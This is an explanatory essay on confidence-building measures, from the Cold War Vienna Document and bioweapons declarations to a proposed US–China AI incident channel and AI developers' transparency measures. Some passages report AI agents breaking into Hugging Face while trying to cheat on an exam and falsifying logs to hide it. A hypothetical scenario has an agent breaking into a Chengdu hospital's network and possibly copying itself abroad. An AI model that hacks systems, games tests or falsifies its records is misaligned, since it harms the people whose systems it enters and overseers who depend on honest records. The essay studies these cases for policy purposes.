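An army on exercise is already in the field with its vehicles, fuel and commanders, so it can invade with little warning. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a Cold War forum of 35 states, tried to reduce that danger in its Helsinki *Final Act* (1975). Its members agreed to report exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting observers was voluntary, and the host decided how many could come and on what conditions. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, so it could gather an army farther inside the country without reporting it.

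The next agreement took more than two and a half years to negotiate in Stockholm. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), the Soviet Union wanted mainly declarations of principle, while NATO wanted specific duties. Agreement became more likely in late summer 1986, when Soviet negotiators signalled that they would accept inspections on their own soil. The two sides argued until the last days about how large an exercise a state could hold without reporting it, and NATO accepted a higher figure than it wanted, as the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported at the time. The resulting rules, in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), applied to all of Europe as far east as the Urals.

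The first Vienna Document followed in 1990. It added a yearly exchange of data on armed forces and major weapons, visits to check the data, and a procedure for questioning unusual military activity. The CSCE has since become the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 participating states. The current version of the document is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), and the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) summarises its thresholds.

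| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to report | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Minimum notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
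| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus 1 to 15 visits to check its data |

Landings from the sea or air have lower thresholds because smaller forces can do serious damage that way. All three agreements are political commitments rather than treaties.

### How the rules slowed an attacker

Under the Stockholm rules, a government that wanted to attack under cover of an exercise had to announce the exercise six weeks ahead, which gave its neighbours time to watch and prepare. If it did not, satellite photographs of the troops would show that it had broken the rules. Each November, states also had to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises, and they could not hold one with more than 40,000 troops unless it was listed. They had to announce any with more than 75,000 troops a year before that calendar was due, so an exercise of that size in the summer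 of 1989 would have needed an announcement by November 1987. This made large exercises harder to use as cover for an attack, because few governments know that far ahead when they will want to start a war.

Observers made it harder to disguise what the troops were doing. Each state could send two, and the host had to give them a map and daily briefings and show them the main combat units. The host still chose the route and could keep them away from restricted sites, and they could use binoculars only with its approval.

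Inspections covered the exercises that a state had not reported. Any state with doubts could ask to inspect a specific area. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to search the area on the ground or from the air, with their own cameras. The host could dispute the reasons for the request but could not delay the inspection by doing so. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that no state could now mass its forces for any purpose without facing prompt questions and a compulsory inspection.

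No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The participants also promised not to use their alliances to get around the quota, presumably because a country's allies could otherwise have used up all three inspections before a rival asked for one.

### Exercises that stay under the limit

Under the Stockholm rules, a state could wait until an exercise started to report it if the troops involved had no advance warning. The state had to invite observers to such an exercise only if it lasted more than 72 hours. The thresholds also applied separately to each exercise under a single operational command, so two neighbouring exercises with separate commands could both fall below them.

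Russia later made heavy use of such provisions, according to *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023). NATO members complained that Russia divided large exercises into smaller ones and described some as surprise tests, keeping each below the 13,000-troop threshold at which observers must attend. Russia replied that advance notice would defeat the purpose of a surprise test. This is true of any one test, but it does not explain why so many tests took place alongside other exercises.

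The thresholds had also become outdated. *A new start for the Vienna Document*, an article the OSCE published in 2010, pointed out that armies had shrunk since the Cold War while the thresholds had barely changed. The deployments before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were dangerous but too small to require observers. States also tended to use up the inspection quotas early in the year, so nobody could demand an inspection in the summer. Russia proposed updates before 2014, but NATO members were not interested. When NATO members later became interested, Russia refused to discuss updates until they ended what it called their containment policy.

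### Before and after the invasion of Ukraine

In spring 2021, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure to ask Russia why its forces were gathering near the border. Russia said it had no duty to answer, though it accepted a Swiss inspection of two border regions. In January 2022, Russia refused a Latvian request to inspect its joint exercise with Belarus, citing Covid-19, and then stopped hosting inspections.

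Russia also told other states on 26 January that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. When those states invoked the procedure for unusual activity, Russia attended none of the required meetings, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026), a British statement to the OSCE. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February.

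The data exchange lasted a little longer. On 16 January 2023, the head of the Russian delegation announced in a letter that Russia would not supply its military data for that year (European Pravda, *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE*, 2023). According to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023), his reasons were that Czechia had stopped carrying out its commitments towards Russia, that Ukraine was withholding its own data, and that anything Russia sent to the other states would reach both of them. By February, 50 states had filed on time and four had filed late, including Ukraine after all. Apart from Russia, only Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing, and neither had filed for years.

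Relations have not recovered. On 6 December 2026, Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* quoted a Russian envoy who rejected any independent role for the OSCE in future limits on conventional forces.

### How much warning does a refusal give?

Sceptics say that confidence-building measures work only when relations are already good. Russia's former defence minister Sergey Shoigu made a version of this argument in 2022, saying that without trust, inspections become a way to gather intelligence. History partly supports him, since the Soviet Union accepted inspections during a thaw with the United States and Russia stopped accepting them as it moved towards war.

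The usual reply is that a state's failure to follow the rules is itself a warning. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, accepted in its 2023 yearbook that the European agreements could not prevent war, but found that the Vienna Document had helped states draw attention to the danger in 2022. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must cease threats and attacks against civilians and civilian infrastructure* (2026) similarly describes Russia and Belarus's failure to engage as an important early warning signal.

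How strong a warning is depends on how often peaceful states do the same thing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{refusal})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{refusal})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{no attack})}$$

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack, and a state planning one would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If peaceful states refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the neighbour's estimate to about 69%. If they refuse 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to about 27%.

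By January 2022 Europe had moved some way towards the second case. Many states had stopped hosting inspections during the pandemic, and Russia had refused to explain its build-up in spring 2021 but had not invaded that year. Its refusal to admit the Latvians was therefore a weaker sign than it would have been in 1990. Russia's absence from every required meeting was stronger evidence, because Covid-19 did not stop it from answering questions. The Russian Federation (2026) says Western states discredited the procedure by using it against Russia while Ukraine was preparing an offensive, but Russia could have made that case at the meetings.

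The early-warning argument is therefore right, but only if states have routinely followed the rules for years, a condition its supporters seldom mention. Otherwise, a breach will not alarm anyone. States are more likely to follow the rules when relations are tolerable, though they need not be friends, as the Helsinki signatories were not. Governments still have to decide how to respond to a warning. *The Art of the Possible* (2022), a study from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, concludes that the Vienna Document let states call out the build-up but not reverse it.

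### Declarations about biology

In September 1986, the month of the Stockholm agreement, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on their own confidence-building measure. The Convention, in force since 1975, did not provide for inspections, and members decided to exchange information each year instead. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991.

Governments now file their declarations by 15 April for the previous calendar year. They list their highest-containment laboratories, with the location, funding and floor area of each, and describe any biological defence programme. They also report unusual outbreaks of disease, their policy on publishing research, relevant laws, vaccine factories, and any offensive or defensive biological programme since 1946. A government with nothing to report on a form can tick a box to say so.

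For most of the measure's history, fewer than half of the members filed declarations, but in the early 2020s roughly 100 of the more than 180 members did so each year. A small United Nations unit in Geneva collects and circulates the declarations but has no mandate to check them. Some governments publish theirs, while others share them only with fellow members.

Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Cheating is hard to detect because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before a visitor arrives. But rejecting the protocol meant continuing without any routine checks.

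A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia lodged the first such complaint in 2022, with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its proposal for an investigation.

### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet Union helped to write the Convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it began to expand its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

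The Soviet Union took part in the yearly declarations from the first round in 1987. Its forms did not disclose its offensive programme, and on paper it had a better record than the many members that filed nothing. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes, exposed it when he defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and were not convinced by their hosts' denials of offensive work. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia admitted to past offensive work in its declaration that year.

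A clean declaration is almost no evidence that a state has no secret programme, because a state with one would submit much the same form. A missing declaration is not much more informative, because so many harmless countries fail to file. The Soviet case suggests that inspections in biology also have limits, since even well-briefed visitors could not get an admission on the spot.

The declarations are still of some use between states that are mostly honest. A high-security laboratory can look suspicious from outside, and a neighbouring state that has already read about it has less reason to assume it is making weapons. A written declaration also gives other states something definite to compare with a defector's account or a satellite image. But in the Soviet case, all the verification came from outside the declaration system.

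### Rules for ships at close quarters

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, governs how their navies behave around each other. During the 1960s, the two navies had shadowed and harassed each other's ships, sometimes causing collisions. They agreed that a ship following another would keep far enough away to avoid hitting it, and that crews would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. As Puscas notes, the agreement also included notices of naval exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, which let them complain without a public quarrel.

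This kind of rule needs no inspectors, because a breach happens in front of the other ship's crew, who can photograph it. Neither navy had to reveal how many missiles it carried or where its submarines were. But the agreement did not address the underlying disputes. In 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

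The AI equivalent would be a rule about behaviour the other side can observe, such as a ban on letting AI agents break into its hospitals' computers. The victim would see the intrusion, but working out who was responsible would be harder than identifying a ship by the number on its hull.

### Counting tanks and copying files

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes the European rules as a model for measures on military AI. Some of these rules would transfer easily. For example, a government could give notice of an exercise with autonomous drones and invite observers.

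These measures would be much harder to apply to AI software itself. A force of 13,000 troops fills roads and railways for days, and ships are easy to see. Governments control both, so a state that signs an agreement can order its forces to comply. A trained AI model is a file that its developer, usually a private company, can copy to another building in hours. The same file may help a doctor with a diagnosis and a hacker with an attack, and nobody can tell which by looking at the building that holds it. The large data centres used to train such models are easier to find, so many verification proposals start with computing power.

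Inspections under the Stockholm agreement could work even though inspectors arrived up to 36 hours after a request, because a tank division could not disappear in that time. An AI developer could replace a model in that time. Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI, because the dangerous material is small and has peaceful uses. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years, even though it needed factories, test sites and a large workforce.

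## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. The agreement does not provide for inspections or limit any models. If the channel works, either government could tell the other that a dangerous AI event was an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. So far, each government has publicly described the channel in only one sentence.

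### What the two governments announced

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's return visit, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national-security incidents involving AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to the defence-policy site War on the Rocks (2026).

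China published its list of results from the September summit in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Item seven creates a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and states that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

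"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's list kept the old term, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is probably cosmetic, but neither text defines either term, so a channel for "super intelligence" incidents could in theory exclude an accident caused by an ordinary model.

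The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details". The American statement gave equally little detail on AI.

### What came of Shenzhen

The leaders were due to work out the details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

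Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader and contains no specific commitment about weapons.

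Bessent's wording also shifted, from "any military decisions" to "major" operations. A drone that chose and hit a single truck would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open or published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue.

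The two governments have publicly stated a shared intention to build a channel, but they have published no trigger for using it, no named contact on either side and no duty to reply. Neither readout places any duty on AI companies, although the companies would usually know about an incident first. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent added only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments may have settled more in private, since they have good reasons not to publish a hotline's working rules, but they would have to tell companies about any duty to report incidents.

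### Older lines between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. It carried text, and operators sent regular test messages to find faults before a crisis. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, the United States used the hotline to tell the Soviet Union that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate.

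That message explained the movements of aircraft that the Soviet Union could observe, so Moscow could check whether they behaved as Washington had said they would. In an AI incident, the receiving government might see only some odd network traffic.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defence. The centres handle routine business, such as notices of missile tests, so their staff exchange messages even when there is no crisis. They also belong to permanent departments, which helps them outlast a change of government. By contrast, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended with the change of American administration,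 largely because of how the American side had staffed it.

The US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres are the closest precedent for an AI channel, because Washington and Moscow extended their work to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the line between them to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. The warning could not undo much, because stolen emails had been appearing in public since the summer. It was also a complaint from the victim, which is much easier to send than the admissions the AI channel is supposed to carry from the side whose system went wrong.

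In 2024 the United Nations tried a simpler approach by opening a global directory of cyber contact points, in which participating states name diplomatic and technical contacts. Its disarmament office sends these contacts test messages. A reply shows that the address works and that somebody reads the messages, but not that this person could explain a cyberattack outside working hours or would have permission to. The United States and China have not publicly taken even the step of naming contacts for AI incidents.

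The United States and China have a discouraging record with their existing military hotline. In February 2023, American officials used it to call about a Chinese balloon over the United States, but Chinese officials refused to answer. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which she thinks can take days or longer.

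### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's ability to find security holes in a simulated hospital. Somebody has mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The agent finds a real hospital in Chengdu that runs the same software, breaks in and starts copying passwords. A few hours later the hospital's admissions system goes down.

Someone has to notice the incident first. The hospital will see that it has an intruder but will probably suspect criminals. The company should have records of what its agent did, but those records may be wrong. According to VOA, agents built with OpenAI models falsified logs to try to hide their activity when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Outsiders may also be the first to notice. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that in October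 researchers spotted a group of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app.

By Saturday morning the American engineers understand what has happened, and the company must decide whether to tell its government. If it does, it might face lawsuits, lost customers and a halt to its testing. Chinese companies have similar worries. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Unless the law requires a report, the American company may patch the error and hope that the hospital never finds out who was responsible.

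If the company does report, an official must judge whether the event is serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington should send a message as soon as it learns of the break-in, while under Chan's it could wait until the admissions system fails. By then, the Chinese authorities may have formed their own view. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but the minor notices would at least keep the channel in regular use.

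It may also be unclear which government should send the message. Tencent attributed its agents' behaviour to "evaluations of third-party models". If the company in our example had been testing a model downloaded from a Chinese developer, Bessent's description of incidents involving a country's own models could apply to either government. It would be simpler to require the country where the agent was running to send the message, but that rule would also fail if the agent had copied itself to rented computers in a third country.

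The message then has to reach somebody who can act on it. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. So an American official might know which department to contact in Beijing, while a Chinese official is less sure whom in Washington to ask for more information. If Freeman is right, the first official to read the message in Beijing will not reply until the leadership has agreed on an answer.

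Beijing must next decide whether to believe the message, which states that the intrusion was an accident. A spy agency that got caught would say the same, and a false explanation is easy to send, so the bare statement should not change Beijing's mind much. Details that a real attacker would want to keep secret, such as the stolen passwords and the addresses of the machines the agent used, would be more convincing. The hospital could compare these with its own records and lock the agent out. The details would still not prove that the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence service might give up its access to one hospital to protect its access to ten others.

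If Beijing believes the message, it can repair the network, ask questions and complain in private; otherwise, it may retaliate. The worst case is that software responds before any official does. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake this for an attack and hit back. Officials would then not speak to each other until after the second round of attacks.

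These steps depend on one another, so moderate reliability at each of them is not enough. Suppose detection, the company's report, the official's decision, delivery and belief each succeed 80% of the time, and that failures at one step do not affect the others. The chance that all five succeed is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

so the channel would do its job in about one incident in three. The 80% is invented, and in practice the failures would probably cluster in the most embarrassing cases. The calculation does show why a faster telephone line would help less than it seems to. Perfect delivery would raise the figure only to about 41%.

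### Secrets and false stories

Governments are often most reluctant to share the details that make a message believable. If the agent entered the Chengdu hospital through a flaw in widely used software, a hospital in Cleveland may have the same flaw, and Chinese intelligence could use a full explanation to attack American hospitals. The explanation would also reveal some of what the company's unreleased model can do. China has its own reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that a Chinese model had broken into an American network could strengthen the case for tighter limits on chip sales. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

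Triolo expects an incident channel to remain useful when relations are tense, but thinks its durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. One practical answer would be to send two messages. The first could go out within an hour and give the time, the affected network and the steps under way to stop the agent. Technical staff could later negotiate how much of the log to share in the second. This would help protect sensitive information, but the first message would be less credible than the second, even though it would arrive when Beijing most needed credible information.

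A government could also use the channel to lie, for example by describing a deliberate attack as a malfunction. No procedure can rule this out. The best protection is probably to use the channel honestly and often, not only in emergencies, because a government that has sent many accurate notices has a reputation to lose, and its rival can compare each new notice with the earlier ones.

The current record is not promising. When Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in an interview, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd. OpenAI had by then admitted that its own agents had hacked into websites, so the remark could be accurate only if he meant deliberate attacks. An administration with that view would be slow to accept a Chinese explanation that an agent had gone wrong.

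### Does domestic reporting have to come first?

Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and could then agree on when to notify each other. He also expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes. He is right that company reporting should come first, because without it a hotline would mostly carry news that the other side already had.

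The channel could still be useful before those systems exist. The hospital's government could use it to complain or ask a question, as Obama did in 2016, without waiting for an American company to admit its involvement. A government that received a question would at least have a reason to contact its own companies. The two governments could also name contacts and send test messages without new laws.

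Questions would also help with another kind of accident. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist who assessed the agreement for War on the Rocks, describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. In such a case, no agent has broken into anything, and the government with the false report does not know it has an incident to declare. It could still ask what the other side's forces were doing, much as European states can under the procedure for unusual military activity. A channel limited to notices of "AI incidents" might not cover such a case.

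### How much hope is reasonable?

Lonergan is cautiously hopeful about confidence-building measures for AI because the United States and the Soviet Union established such measures during the Cold War, when they had little trust in each other. Washington and Beijing both want to win the competition in AI, but neither wants to stumble into a war, least of all a nuclear one. She thinks that shared fear is enough for a hotline but not for arms control, because cheating would be hard to detect and neither side knows what military advantage it would be giving up.

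She also expects a voluntary channel to do little beyond improving communication, and warns that negotiators may treat the talks as an achievement in themselves and forget the military danger they were meant to reduce. In the autumn of 2026, the two governments held two summits without publishing a definition of an incident, which gives this worry some support.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suspects that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He may be right about ambitious agreements, but it is less clear that rivalry prevents the two governments from exchanging contact details.

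Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang want to go further. Both took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they published their proposals shortly before the September summit. Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or from attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a dedicated military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries use the term for the same degree of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

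Sisson's rule would still let people order an attack, and it could not stop an agent acting without orders. Its main value for the incident channel would be to settle in advance how the other side should interpret an incident. If both countries had promised that no machine would start such an attack on its own, an autonomous intrusion into a command network would be either an accident or a broken promise. The government responsible would have to explain which, and could not defend the intrusion as normal practice. Sisson told VOA that news of such an incident should reach both leaders quickly.

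The two countries can build on a narrow promise that Xi and President Joe Biden made in Lima in November 2024 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. It covers the decision but not the information that leads to it, so a president who launched missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an incoming attack would not have broken the promise. Lora Saalman of SIPRI sees the statement as an important point of agreement, but notes signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

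The talks in which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft may be a more useful model for the incident channel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI forum that draws on that experience. They find that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from attending. Because the Hugging Face and Tencent cases are already public, officials at such a forum could debate whether each should have triggered a message, and where to set the threshold, without revealing new secrets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

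## Confidence-building measures taken by AI developers

Washington and Beijing can use an incident channel to share only what companies tell them. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on what companies themselves could do. Shoker and colleagues describe six measures proposed by participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, content provenance and watermarks, joint exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. The participants left out cyber risks, which they thought deserved a separate forum. Three years later, break-ins by AI agents are among the incidents that worry governments most, so the measures have to cover cyber risks too.

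### Hotlines and incident reports

In a hotline call after a military incident, a state should be able to tell its rival who or what was responsible. Shoker and colleagues show how hard this can be using the case of Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship identified it correctly but kept quiet because he trusted the system more than his own judgement. An American official who called Tehran at that moment could have repeated the system's error in good faith.

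The main hotline project in 2026, the US–China channel, is between governments. Rival companies that want to coordinate also face competition law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He thinks such an agreement would need an antitrust exemption from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A call to warn a competitor about an escaped agent would probably raise fewer legal problems than an agreement to slow development.

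Incident sharing lets other developers check their own systems for the same fault. Workshop participants proposed a database of security incidents caused by AI models, perhaps run by a body like the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. Participants could not settle what counts as an incident, why a company would report one, or how anyone would check the report without exposing trade secrets and users' data. Voluntary reports can therefore leave incidents out and mislead readers, because a company that reports ten incidents may look more dangerous than one that reports none when it is only more honest or better at noticing them.

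Developers have since made some serious admissions. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam. In September, Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

### Deadlines in California and New York

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, describes two US state laws that turn voluntary incident reporting by AI developers into a legal requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such an incident. Both laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks, and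 California's protects whistleblowers.

These duties partly address the workshop's question about incentives, because a company that must report an incident anyway has less to gain from hiding it. But the penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. Reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident and deciding that it meets the legal definition.

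Neither deadline is short enough for a crisis. In the example of the Chengdu hospital, a report filed on the third day could arrive after China had retaliated, and it would go to a state government rather than to the US federal government. The laws are better suited to finding patterns across incidents than to explaining a single incident as it happens.

### System cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results. Readers learn something about the model's abilities without access to it, and the developer can leave out details that would help a competitor copy the model.

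Outsiders often cannot check the contents of a model or system card. Shoker and colleagues point out that a card may describe the base model, while the public can use only a version with further safety training. Repeating the developer's tests may then give different results even if the card is accurate. The problem is worse between military rivals, because each has reasons to exaggerate some abilities and understate others.

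The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each report explains whether Anthropic thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and can cover models that only its own staff use. Outside reviewers can receive a nearly complete version and publish their criticism. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, and Anthropic decides whether a report meets those conditions. None of its models required a review when the policy took effect, though the company was running pilots.

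Standards vary widely across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral's objection has merit on verification, since anyone can test an open model without the developer's permission, but open release does not show what the developer tested beforehand.

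### Watermarks and provenance records

In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Two kinds of label could help a rival or the public recognise such a fake. A provenance record, cryptographically attached to a file, can list the model that made the content and any later edits. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as unusual sequences of words that a model produces in text and a detector can recognise.

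Watermarks are easy to defeat. Paraphrasing can remove them from text, and ordinary compression can remove some from images. An attacker can also add a watermark to authentic material. In a crisis this may be more dangerous than removal, because a government could dismiss a genuine video of an atrocity as AI-made. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that content is authentic, since not every developer uses them. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states could still promise, even unilaterally, to label AI content in their own diplomatic and security work.

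Watermarking seems to have become a lower political priority. It was prominent in the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a new voluntary accord with President Trump. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, outside auditors and a board committee. None of these layers deals with labelling content, and the accord has no penalties.

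### Joint exercises

In joint red teaming, several organisations attack the same models and see the results for themselves. Shoker and colleagues note that participants need little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats could take part. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis and learn how the others would respond. Both kinds of exercise can mislead if a participant hides its best model or acts more cautiously than it would in a real emergency. Rivals with little trust in each other may struggle to organise even a simulation.

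By 2026, developers were giving some outsiders deeper access than they would get from a joint event. Anthropic let METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei wants to make such access permanent by giving evaluators desks and badges at the company and letting them publish without its editorial control. Governments also test frontier models through their own institutes. The September accord does not include table-top exercises, although the Hugging Face break-in would provide a ready-made scenario.

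### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The most detailed joint exercise between competitors took place in June and early July 2025. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used standard developer interfaces, and each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so the other could see how the models behaved without them. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

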